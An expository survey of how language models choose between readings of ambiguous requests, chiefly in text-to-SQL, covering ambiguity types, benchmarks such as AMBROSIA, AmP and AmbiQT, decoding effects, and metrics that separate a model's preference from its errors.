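# Which reading a language model chooses when a request is ambiguous: measuring the preference across ambiguity types and decoding methods

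## Ambiguous requests and what counts as a preference between readings

A request is ambiguous when it has more than one reading, or valid meaning in its context. For example, a customer might ask "What activities does each gym offer?" about several gyms that all run yoga but have no other classes in common to all of them. One correct answer is yoga, the only class every gym offers, and the other is a separate list of classes for each gym. A receptionist might ask which answer the customer wants, but a language model tends to pick one reading and answer, and it tends to pick the same reading across many questions of this form.

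Researchers have measured that preference mostly in text-to-SQL, the task of translating an ordinary question into SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Text-to-SQL is practical for this because a program can run the model's query and the rows it returns show which reading the model took, whereas the reading behind a paragraph of prose is often a matter of opinion. The gym question comes from Saparina and Lapata's *AMBROSIA* (2024), a set of 1,277 ambiguous questions over 846 small databases.

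### Ambiguity as a difference in results

Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent SQL queries answer it correctly. Two queries are non-equivalent if their results differ in more than layout. Formally, Q is the set of all non-equivalent queries that someone could write for a database D with known structure and contents, and f(s) is the set of queries in Q that correctly answer the question s. For the gym question, f(s) contains one query that returns the shared classes and one that returns every pairing of a gym with a class.

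Under this definition, two queries that look different but fetch the same data count as one reading. For example, Saparina and Lapata gave the question "What kind of crop does each farm offer?" to Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta. It wrote two queries that differed only in the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicate rows. Both queries listed the crops farm by farm, so they count as the same reading.

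The harder part of the definition is f, because someone has to decide which queries are acceptable answers. Saparina and Lapata adapted their definition from *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* by Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues, who tried their own version on 272 questions from an existing test set. At least one of their two annotators marked 112 of the questions as ambiguous, but the two agreed only about 62% of the time. Running the queries shows whether two answers differ, but not whether both are acceptable. Floratou and colleagues also count a request for "details of a sale" as ambiguous, because a user might be equally happy with different sets of columns. AMBROSIA deliberately excludes this kind of looseness.

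Outside databases there is no result to compare, so Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used logical consequences instead in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. They call a sentence ambiguous if its readings have different implications for whether a second sentence is true. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can be an announcement of bad news, which contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car", or an expression of worry, which leaves the matter open. When crowdworkers had to pick one label for such pairs, their agreement score was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.67 after the researchers rewrote the sentences to remove the ambiguity. When workers saw the possible readings of a sentence side by side, an average of 93.7% accepted all the correct ones. People who start from different readings can evidently accept each other's, which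 is some reason to call both readings valid even when one comes to mind first.

### Types of ambiguity

A request has scope ambiguity when it is unclear how much of the sentence a word such as "each" or "every" applies to. The gym question can be about all the gyms together (the collective reading) or about each gym separately (the distributive reading). In set notation, the collective answer is {c : every gym offers c} and the distributive answer is {(g, c) : gym g offers c}. Philosophers often use "collective" in a slightly different sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), "The politicians lifted the piano" is collective if the group lifted it together and no single politician did. The gym case differs because every gym offers yoga on its own.

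Attachment ambiguity is uncertainty about which part of a sentence a modifier applies to. Saparina and Lapata's example is a request for "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire", which is a type of contract. In the high reading, the contract applies to both professions. In the low reading, it applies only to the editors, so the answer includes all screenwriters, whatever their contract. If all the screenwriters in the database are on work-for-hire contracts, the queries for the two readings return the same rows, and the request is not ambiguous under AMBROSIA's definition. It is still ambiguous for Floratou and colleagues, who treat queries as equivalent only if they agree on every possible database.

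The phrase "high attachment" covers two constructions. In "The boy saw the man with the telescope", which Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) use in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, the high reading attaches "with the telescope" to the verb, so the boy used the telescope to see. In the low reading, the man had the telescope. In the request about screenwriters and editors, the high reading applies the modifier to both nouns. Saparina and Lapata describe their high reading as attachment to the verb "show", but in their own paraphrase the modifier restricts which people are shown, not how they are shown. A model could favour the high reading in one construction and the low reading in the other, so a result for one should not be generalised to both.

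AMBROSIA uses "vagueness" to mean doubt about which entities a general term refers to. In a banking database, for example, "Who issued CD Special?" may ask for the bank, the branch or both. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that many scholars treat vagueness as separate from ambiguity. Philosophers usually identify a vague term by its borderline cases, as with "is bald". The bank example is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls generality: someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters" leaves open which sister, without using a phrase that has two meanings. The number of readings matters more for measurement than the label does. *AMBROSIA* treats "both" as a third reading, while *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) drops it on the ground that it is not independent of the first two. A model that chose evenly among three readings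 would name a single entity two-thirds of the time, but if "both" were dropped, it would always name a single entity.

Other types come up less often in this research. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues include pronoun reference ("Mary saw the woman and she smiled", where either may have smiled) and the grouping of conjunctions. "The man drank and ate or swam" can mean that he either drank and ate or else swam, or that he drank and either ate or swam. Ambiguity can also come from how the data is organised. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues, 2023) gives the question "What is the capacity of O2 Arena?", which has two answers if the database has one column for standing capacity and another for seating. "Total rice production" may refer to a figure stored in the database or to a sum that the query must compute.

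Researchers disagree about which ambiguities come from language and which come from the data. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) classes all three AMBROSIA types as linguistic and contrasts them with the overlapping names and tables in Bhaskar and colleagues' test set. *Semantic-aware Decoding* attributes one of the three, vagueness, to the database. The second view seems to fit the bank example better, because the question would have a single answer if the database recorded banks but not branches.

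### Skew, error and missed ambiguity

A model has a skew when its choices among valid readings depart systematically from a stated reference distribution, the simplest being an equal split. One answer to the gym question cannot reveal a skew, because any answer has to follow some reading. If a model gave separate lists for ninety-five of a hundred such questions, that pattern would reveal one. Using an equal split as the reference does not imply that half of all users want each reading.

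An error is an answer that fits no valid reading. For example, Llama 3 70B answered the request "For every program, list the activity descriptions" by returning each programme's description where its name should have been. An error does not show which reading the model prefers, so a count of preferences has to exclude it.

An answer that is acceptable for an ambiguous request can become an error when the user says more. A separate list for each gym is a fair reply to the original question but a wrong one to "Which classes do all the gyms share?" *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes a "default entity trap", in which models choose the globally dominant meaning, such as the American version of something over the British one, against the user's explicit intention. This is an error, though it may well have the same cause as a skew. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) also found signs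 that models keep to a salient reading despite a clarification, and suggests that they may lack the facts needed to answer under any other.

A model's reply may not show a preference between readings if the model lacks the knowledge to answer under more than one of them. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They distinguish the set of all correct answers to a question x, written W(x), from the subset M(x) to which a model assigns more than negligible probability. If a model knows only the 2016 film, M(x) contains one answer, and calling the reply a preference would be misleading. In text-to-SQL, a tester can avoid part of this problem by giving the model the database contents, as Saparina and Lapata did. The model might still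 be unable to write the query for one of the readings, which the tester can check by asking for that reading unambiguously.

A model may also fail to notice the ambiguity, and its answer alone will not show whether it noticed. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested noticing separately from acting by giving ten models the same 1,000 questions in two ways. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly said yes for 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked just to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time and almost never sought clarification. The models were already old by 2026 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest), so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

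A model that calls a request ambiguous has not necessarily detected an ambiguity. In AMBROSIA, Llama 3 70B recognised 81.2% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous but classified only 26.1% of unambiguous ones correctly, so it labelled most questions of both kinds ambiguous. A high detection rate on ambiguous questions therefore means little without the corresponding rate on unambiguous ones. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) describes models as implicitly committing to one interpretation. A model could do this because it failed to notice the alternative or because it noticed the alternative and silently chose against it.

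Some choices between readings are simply sensible. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compare "I ate spaghetti with a fork" with "I ate spaghetti with meatballs". The grammar permits the same two attachments in both sentences, and readers use what they know about forks and meatballs to choose the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could in principle mean that the same person is in every accident. A model that split its answers evenly between the two readings of that sentence would be a worse reader than one that always chose the sensible reading. AMBROSIA's questions are different because the database leaves both readings open, but one may still be more likely than the other. Floratou and colleagues argue for a definition of ambiguity that takes the likelihood of each reading into account. Until a test set records those likelihoods,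 a departure from an equal split shows that a model favors one reading, but not whether it should.

### How a model arrives at one answer

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the request x and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole query with tokens t₁ … tₙ is the product of the individual steps:

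P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Very few of these steps can determine which reading the model chooses. AMBROSIA records a correct query, called a gold query, for each reading of the farm question. The distributive query begins by selecting the farm's name and then the crop's, while the collective query selects only the crop's, so the two differ at the first token after SELECT. Suppose, for simplicity, that this token determines the reading and that the model gives the distributive option a probability of 0.7 and the collective option 0.3.

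Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it would produce the distributive query every time, exactly as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so about 70 runs in 100 would come out distributive. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the split between the two options becomes roughly 84 to 16, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. (Beam search, another method, keeps several high-scoring partial outputs alive at once.)

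The same probabilities can therefore look like a slight preference or an absolute rule, depending on the decoding method. Decoding settings can differ even within a single study. When Saparina and Lapata asked models to write out every reading, they ran the open models at a temperature of 0.5 and OpenAI's at 0. Testers can't set the temperature on some newer models. According to Anthropic's *Legacy models*, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, returns an error if a caller tries to do so.

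## Test sets that pair one request with several correct answers

Most text-to-SQL test sets, including the well-known Spider and BIRD, record one gold query per question. A program runs the model's query and marks it right if its result matches the gold query's result, and wrong otherwise.

A score based on one recorded answer per question cannot show which reading a model prefers, because an answer marked wrong may be an error or may be valid under a reading that the test's author did not record. Suppose a question has readings A and B, and the author recorded only A. A model that always chooses B scores zero, the same as a model that cannot write SQL at all.

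One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction involving a particular bank. The gold query counts an account once for every matching row and returns 2,260. Counting each account only once gives 55, presumably what most people would want. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, gave four models 79 BIRD questions for which they judged two readings valid. The models scored 25% against the gold queries and 57% when either reading counted as correct. Of the 236 answers that BIRD's scoring marked wrong, 99 followed the other reading.

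The recorded reading also depends on who wrote the question. When a question asks for the highest or lowest of something and several rows tie, the queries written specifically for BIRD and Spider return a single row more than 90% of the time. Spider also contains questions from two older datasets, Geo and Restaurants, whose queries return a single row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that always returned one row would score much higher on the first group than on the second.

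Researchers disagree about whether tied results make a question ambiguous. Xu and colleagues accept both answers. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of BIRD, classes a gold query that returned only one of several tied accounts as incorrect SQL. It counts 134 incorrect gold queries and 14 ambiguous questions, and a different policy on ties would change both numbers. In *ARCS*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tell models to return all ties, reasoning that the issue would otherwise make nearly every question ambiguous.

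Gold queries can also be wrong, so a mismatch may be the model's error, the annotator's error or a second valid reading. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports annotation errors in 263 of the 498 questions in a smaller version of BIRD. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) lists 44 ambiguous cases, including a request about "Fresno schools" in which the gold query uses the county and the model's query uses the city. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends recording several acceptable queries and marking the questions that have more than one reading. AMBROSIA, AmP and AmbiQT had already included several answers per item, though they record them in different ways.

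### Building a database around the ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata started AMBROSIA by choosing 16 subject areas, such as banking and hospitality. They then asked OpenChat, a small open language model, for concepts that would force an ambiguity. For each type, the model received a pattern to follow and ten examples:

- **Scope:** things that each have many components, one of which is common to many of them (gyms, classes and yoga).
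- **Attachment:** two kinds of thing that share a property and can have the same value for it (screenwriters, editors and their contracts).
- **Vagueness:** a question that two general kinds of answer would fit (a bank or a branch).

They kept 881 of the model's 1,883 suggestions. One rejected suggestion paired "Major Studio" with "Indie Producer" as answers to the question of who produced a film. The two rarely produce the same film, so the question would usually have had only one answer.

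OpenChat next wrote the SQL to create the tables and fill them with data. The data had to separate the readings. For the request about screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire, let S be the screenwriters, E the editors and W everyone on that contract. The two readings ask for:

High: (S ∩ W) ∪ (E ∩ W)

Low: S ∪ (E ∩ W)

The results differ only by the screenwriters without the contract, so the database needs at least one of them. It also needs an editor without the contract, or a query that ignored the contract would return the same rows as the low reading. Saparina and Lapata therefore instructed OpenChat to include people of both professions with and without the contract. For scope questions, all the gyms must share at least one class, or the collective reading returns nothing. OpenChat did not always produce such a class, so they let it link yoga to several gyms and added any missing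 links afterwards. After they removed databases that looked unnatural, 846 remained, with about five tables each and usually three to five rows per table.

People wrote the final questions. For scope and attachment ambiguities, a program generated the gold queries from templates and drafted clumsy questions such as "What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?" Twenty crowdworkers rewrote the drafts and added an unambiguous question for each reading.

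For vagueness, Saparina and Lapata worked in the opposite direction, first merging the specific tables into a general one. "Bank" and "Branch", for example, became "Banking Institution". Ten other workers wrote questions and queries for the merged version. Saparina and Lapata then restored the original tables, which made each question vague, and the single query became three, for the bank, the branch and both. This produced more varied queries than templates would have. For all three types, a program ran the gold queries to check that they returned distinct, non-empty results.

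AMBROSIA contains 501 scope questions and 362 attachment questions, each with two readings, and 414 vague questions, each with two or three. The vague questions have 1,239 readings in total, so 411 of them must have three. An equal split gives each reading of those 411 questions a third.

Recent studies often use only part of the set. *Probing Ambiguity*, for example, tests models on 131 ambiguous questions. If these divide evenly among the types, there are about 44 of each, and a model with no preference between two readings could easily choose one of them 60% of the time by chance.

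### Generating a sentence together with its meanings

AmP, short for "ambiguous parsing", uses no database. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues wrote templates with slots for nouns and verbs, and a program fills the same slots in a sentence and in two logical formulas. The templates cover attachment, pronouns, conjunctions and two kinds of scope ambiguity, which differ in whether "every" comes first ("every cow saw a dog") or second ("a cow saw every dog"). The formulas for "every cow saw a dog" are:

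One dog for all the cows: ∃x ∀y ∃a. cow(y) ∧ dog(x) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, y) ∧ patient(a, x)

Possibly different dogs: ∀x ∃y ∃a. cow(x) ∧ dog(y) ∧ saw(a) ∧ agent(a, x) ∧ patient(a, y)

Here a is the event of seeing, the agent is whoever sees, and the patient is whatever the agent sees. Apart from variable names, the formulas differ only in whether "there is a dog" comes before or after "for every cow".

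A program compares a model's formula with the two gold formulas after putting the parts in alphabetical order, and it ignores variable names. The gold formulas are slightly wrong. Taken literally, both mean that everything is a cow, because they join "cow" to the rest with "and" where a logic textbook would use "if it is a cow, then". A model that wrote the textbook version would match neither. This probably does little harm because the prompts show AmP's notation in use, but a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar notation.

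Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose words that keep both readings possible. In the attachment sentences, they paired verbs of seeing with telescopes and binoculars, and verbs of handling with gloves and tongs. The program can generate many sentences this way, and one of their experiments used 200 of each type. However, AmP's sentences are descriptions, and a user would have little reason to send an assistant "the man drank and ate or swam". They also come without any preceding conversation, which people normally use to resolve such ambiguities.

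### Changing the database under an existing question

Bhaskar and colleagues made AmbiQT by keeping Spider's questions and altering its databases until a second query fitted. They did this in four ways, which produced 3,046 items:

| What changes | Alteration | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Two columns with similar names replace one | 1,240 |
| Table | Two tables with similar names replace one | 1,417 |
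| Join | A new table repeats one column, so a query can read the column directly or fetch it from the new table | 288 |
| Aggregate | A new table stores figures such as averages, so a query can calculate them or look them up | 101 |

ChatGPT supplied the new names for columns and tables. Bhaskar and colleagues dropped the original column name because Spider's questions often repeat it word for word, which would have favoured that column. They wanted both options to be about equally relevant, so that a well-calibrated model would rank them close together.

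The new names do not always achieve this. One question asks for the names of high-school students, and the two columns are "full_name" and "given_name". Someone who asks for students' names probably wants the full ones.

Saparina and Lapata object that these databases are unrealistic, since a competent designer would not put a "Scriptwriters" table next to a "Screenwriters" table with the same content. Duplication also weakens the measurement. If both tables hold the same rows, both queries return the same answer, so they would count as one reading under AMBROSIA's definition. A consistent choice between them would show which table name a model tends to pick, but very little about how it interprets the request.

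### What these methods control and what they miss

AmP is the most tightly controlled, because the two formulas for each sentence differ only in how they resolve the ambiguity, but its sentences are the least like real requests. AmbiQT pairs ordinary questions with contrived databases. In AMBROSIA, people wrote the questions, but for databases that a language model had built to make those questions ambiguous.

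Templates can also make one reading harder to answer than the other. All of AMBROSIA's scope questions use one database layout. The distributive query joins the tables and lists the pairs, while the collective query has to count the gyms that offer each class and compare that count with the total number of gyms. A model might favour the distributive reading because its query is easier to write. Xu and colleagues met the same problem with ties and counts, where the reading that benchmark authors usually record also needs the simpler SQL. AMBROSIA's unambiguous questions show whether a model can write each query, but a model that can write both might still favour the easier one. Difficulty is less of a concern in the screenwriter example, where the low query is the high query with a condition removed.

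AMBROSIA's annotators were native English speakers who knew SQL or had managed databases. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that this may bias the wording of the questions, and suggest paraphrasing them. Someone who knows databases may well phrase a request differently from a gym's customer. AmP and AmbiQT are also in English only. Bhaskar and colleagues note that ambiguity may take different forms in other languages, so a preference measured on "each" may not hold for its translations.

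Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid contrived databases. They point out that AMBROSIA's databases average 22 rows and that each question has only one ambiguous point. For ARCS, they took six existing databases, averaging nearly two million rows, and looked for questions that were already ambiguous. One question asks for the total revenue for each nation in 1995. Revenue can be counted before or after discounts, and with or without returned items. The nation can be the customer's or the supplier's, and any of four dates could determine whether a sale falls in 1995. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 readings.

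Finding all the readings of such questions is slow and error-prone. Hu and colleagues did the annotation themselves, spending about 2.5 hours on each question, and ended up with 101 questions. After their first round, more than 60% of the questions still had errors, such as missing readings. AMBROSIA's annotators don't have to search for readings because its patterns supply them in advance, although a question may also have readings that its pattern doesn't include.

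### Valid readings and likely readings

A list of gold queries records f(s), the valid answers to a question s, but not P(r | s), the probability that someone who asks s means reading r.

The difference affects what a skew implies. Suppose 80% of the people who ask what activities each gym offers want separate lists, and a model can give only one answer. A model that always gave separate lists would satisfy 80% of them, and one that split its answers equally would satisfy 50%. A model that matched the users' split, giving separate lists 80% of the time, would satisfy only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because its choice would often differ from the user's. The model with the largest skew would serve users best, provided that it favoured the reading most of them wanted.

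AMBROSIA and AmbiQT don't include the probability that a person would mean each reading, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues collected human judgements on only 80 of AmP's sentences. AMBROSIA's annotators wrote out the readings, but nobody asked them which one they would have meant. The way the databases were built may also make an unlikely reading look more plausible than it would be in practice. In an ordinary database, there might be no class that every gym offers, and the empty result would suggest that the customer wanted a separate list for each gym. AMBROSIA's databases always contain a shared class, so that clue is missing.

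Hu and colleagues keep only realistic readings, so "March or April 2017" cannot mean March of any year. They then randomly pick one of the remaining readings as the one a simulated user intends, which treats them all as equally likely.

Each item in SpecBridge, a test set by Xu and colleagues, has one ambiguous request and two others that each spell out one reading. Two of the researchers reviewed 307 items and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. In most of the rejected items, the wording already favoured one reading or a convention determined it, as with "between", which in SQL includes both endpoints.

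They also counted how often the gold queries in BIRD and Spider use each reading. Where the wording left the choice open, 12.3% of the queries for questions about ties returned every tied row, and 8.6% of the queries for certain counting questions counted each entity once. These figures come closer to P(r | s) than anything in AMBROSIA, but they describe the habits of people who write test queries, which may differ from what users want. Xu and colleagues kept a type of choice if at least 1% of the gold queries used the rarer reading, which left 204 items, so a reading used in 1% of queries counts as just as valid as one used in half of them.

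## Turning outputs into a measure of skew

### Labelling each output

A program that compares the results of a model's query and the gold queries has to ignore layout. Saparina and Lapata reduce every result to the set of values in it. When they asked Llama 3 70B for the sound designs and music scores created by Thomas Newman, one of its queries returned the two kinds of work in separate columns, while the gold query put both in one column. The values were the same, so the query counted as correct under the high reading.

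This comparison can miss mistakes. A query that paired every gym with every class would return the same values as the correct list of each gym's classes, as long as every class ran at some gym. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that false matches are possible but found few.

Extra columns, however, count as errors. Another AMBROSIA question asks for all youth hostels, but only the hotels that have rooms priced at 50. One of Llama's queries found the right places but also returned their locations, so it did not match, even though its reading was clear from the SQL. In a sample of 50 failures, wrong output columns made up 29% of the errors. If a model adds columns more often under one reading than under the other, strict matching will distort the count.

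Hu and colleagues accept extra columns in ARCS. This avoids the problem but creates another, because a single query can match two gold queries by returning gross revenue in one column and net revenue in another. ARCS gives that answer full marks. A measure of preference should label it "both" rather than assign it to whichever reading the program checks first.

The program then discards duplicates, which it should identify by comparing the queries' results rather than their text. Llama 3 70B wrote an average of 2.4 different queries for each ambiguous AMBROSIA question, but these produced an average of only 2.0 different results. Without this step, the two distributive queries the model wrote for the farm question would count as two votes for the same reading.

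If n_A outputs follow reading A and n_B follow reading B, then:

Share of A = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the one about gyms. It gives separate lists for 60, gives only the shared classes for 20, and makes errors on 20. The distributive share excludes the errors, so it is 60 / 80, or 75%.

A model can also state its reading in words, which helps when the answer isn't a query. Xu and colleagues found that when their four models stated a reading, it matched the SQL in 99–100% of responses. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, three annotators judged whether the readings stated by a model Saparina and Lapata had trained supported the accompanying answers, and over 90% of the judgements were positive. Stated readings therefore seem safe to use as labels, but only for responses that include one.

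### What recall and full coverage measure

Researchers who work on ambiguous requests usually report recall and full coverage, which Saparina and Lapata call AllFound. Let G(i) be the set of gold readings for question i, and O(i) the set of those readings that appear among the model's outputs. For N questions:

Recall = Σ |O(i)| / Σ |G(i)|

Full coverage = (number of questions with O(i) = G(i)) / N

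Neither score depends on which reading is missing. Consider three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions with two readings and make no errors:

| Model | Only A | Only B | Both | Recall | Full coverage | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 80% | 60% | 62.5% |

Models 1 and 2 have the same recall and coverage, but only Model 2 has a skew. Every query Model 2 writes is correct, so it would get a perfect accuracy score if either reading were accepted.

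Model 3 shows a weakness of the share. This model never gives B alone, yet its share of A is only 62.5%, because each of the 60 complete answers counts once for A and once for B. A tester can avoid this by reporting separately on the questions that received a single reading. Xu and colleagues instead ask for one main query and up to two alternatives. The main query shows which reading the model puts first even when it supplies both.

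Recall and full coverage help show how much evidence a share is based on. For questions with two readings, the proportion with at least one valid reading in the output is 2 × recall − full coverage. Llama 3 70B, when told to write a query for every reading, had a recall of 41.5% on scope questions and 12.7% on attachment questions, with full coverage of 2.9% and 0.3%. Its share is therefore based on about 80% of the scope questions but only about 25% of the attachment questions. The model might favour a different reading on the other 75% of attachment questions if it could answer them.

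### Scores for a list of outputs and for a pair of formulas

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use a form of full coverage for AmP, where each sentence has two gold formulas, F₀ and F₁. They take a model's k best outputs for each sentence. Let c₀(i) be 1 if F₀ is among the outputs for sentence i and 0 if it is not, and define c₁(i) in the same way for F₁. Then:

ZM_k = (100 / N) × Σ c₀(i) × c₁(i)

The product is 1 only if both formulas are present, so ZM_k is the percentage of sentences for which the model produced both. A larger k makes the test easier. (At k = 5, most of the models scored zero on most types of ambiguity.)

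ZM_k does not show how close a missing formula came to being included. For that, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues calculate a forced-choice probability. They feed each gold formula to the model one token at a time and record the probability that the model gives to each token, whether or not it would have written it. The formula's score is the probability of its least probable token:

m(F) = minimum over j of P(tⱼ | x, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

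P(F₀) = m(F₀) / (m(F₀) + m(F₁))

For example, if the least probable token has a probability of 0.3 in F₀ and 0.1 in F₁, the forced-choice probability of F₀ is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that multiplying all the token probabilities, the more obvious method, gave both formulas very low scores. It also tends to give longer formulas lower scores. In "The boy saw the man with the telescope", the formula for the low reading is longer because it needs an extra event in which the man has the telescope.

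The minimum reduces that penalty but can hide a preference. Suppose the two formulas begin with the same tokens, one of which has a probability of 0.01 because the notation is unusual. Where the formulas diverge, the model gives 0.9 to F₀ and 0.1 to F₁, and all other tokens have a probability of 1. Both minimums are 0.01, so the forced-choice probability is 50%. Multiplying the token probabilities instead gives 90% for F₀, because the shared tokens cancel out.

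Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model would follow a mixture of readings in its prompt. They gave each model ten worked examples, varied the proportion r that used F₀ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and calculated two errors. One concerns the formulas that the model writes. If q₀(r) and q₁(r) are the proportions of test sentences for which it writes F₀ and F₁, and R is the set of 11 values of r, the dataset-level error is:

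FDM = (1 / |R|) × Σᵣ ( |q₀(r) − r| + |q₁(r) − (1 − r)| )

The item-level error uses the forced-choice probability Pᵢ(F₀) for each sentence instead:

FIM = (1 / |R|) × Σᵣ (1 / N) × Σᵢ (Pᵢ(F₀) − r)²

Lower FDM and FIM scores are better, but they are hard to interpret without baselines. An FDM of 1 can mean that a model never writes either formula correctly, or that it is completely skewed, ignoring the examples and always writing F₀. In the second case, its error at each r is 2(1 − r), which averages 1. A model whose forced-choice probability stays at 50% regardless of the examples has an FIM of 0.10. A score near 0.10 therefore doesn't show that the model has followed its prompt, and some published scores for attachment and pronouns are about that high.

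### Forced choice and free generation

A forced choice can reveal a preference between two answers that a model would never generate. Llama-13B, for example, never produced a correct formula, so its FDM was 1.00. Its FIM was only 0.04 to 0.06 because its probabilities followed the examples fairly well.

Free generation shows what users receive, but not how strongly the model favoured that answer, and errors remove many questions from the count. Forced choice keeps every question, but the model's ability still has some effect on the result, because unfamiliar notation in one formula lowers that formula's score regardless of how the model interprets the sentence.

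Researchers can also apply forced choice to ordinary sentences. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, followed "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" with either "That is, Andrei had a telescope" or "That is, Danny had a telescope". They measured the gap between the two continuations in perplexity, a score that rises as a text becomes less probable. They expected a small gap after the ambiguous sentence and a larger one after an explicit sentence such as "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope".

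The gaps were not significantly smaller for the ambiguous sentences than for the explicit ones. With no words connecting the two sentences, only one model did significantly better than chance at picking the right continuation of an explicit sentence. A gap after an ambiguous sentence is weak evidence of a preference when the same method often fails on sentences with only one reading. The size of the gap also depended heavily on the connecting words. For "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag", Mistral's gap was 48.5 with no connecting words and 12.8 with "That is".

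Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, placed the same sentence, such as "Every child climbed a tree", after either a story in which the children climbed different trees or one in which they all climbed the same tree. They calculated the sentence's surprisal after each story, −log P(sentence | story), and counted the reading whose story gave the lower surprisal as the preferred one. This avoids comparing two differently worded answers, but one story might make the sentence more probable for an unrelated reason, such as repeating more of its words. The binary label also treats a tiny difference like a large one, so Fang and colleagues also analysed the surprisal values.

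### When a model reveals no probabilities

A tester needs a model's token probabilities to compute any of these forced-choice scores or to run a beam search, and can do neither if the company that runs the model keeps them private. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their analyses of uncertainty for this reason. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

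One alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the readings. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 50 translations of each ambiguous Chinese sentence per model. If a model's true share for one reading is 90%, a count based on 50 samples will typically fall within about 8 percentage points of it. Rare readings are harder to detect, since a reading with a probability of 2% would be missing from all 50 samples about 36% of the time. The count also depends on the temperature.

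Another option is to ask the model which answer is more likely, but its reply may not match its probabilities. Hu and Levy give the example of "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Asking requires the model to report a judgement about language as well as make it. Across six models and four tasks, reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking did. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

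*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared asking a model with reading its probabilities, using 21 open models and pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Both methods were fairly accurate, but the agreement between them was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's replies also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of very similar models.

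Both studies concern the wording of sentences, not the choice between readings, so the disagreement could be larger or smaller for readings. Wildenburg and colleagues got better results from more explicit prompts, so asking the model isn't always the worse method. Still, a model's answer about which reading is more natural is poor evidence of which one it will act on.

A tester who asks the model to choose between readings A and B should present them in both orders. Let d be the model's real preference for A over B, in log-odds, and let e be a bias towards whichever option is labelled "1". The log-odds of choosing A are d + e when A comes first and d − e when B comes first. Song and colleagues average the two, which leaves d.

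### Separating preference from ability

A share can differ from 50% even when a model has no preference, because errors drop out of the count and one reading may cause more errors than the other. Suppose a model attempts readings A and B equally often, but writes A correctly 90% of the time and B only 30%. The observed share of A is:

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

In general, let p be the probability that the model attempts A, and let a and b be its success rates for A and B. The observed share s is:

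s = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A tester can measure a and b by asking for each reading in unambiguous words, and then solve for p:

p = sb / (sb + (1 − s)a)

With s = 0.75, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, p is 0.5, so the apparent preference disappears.

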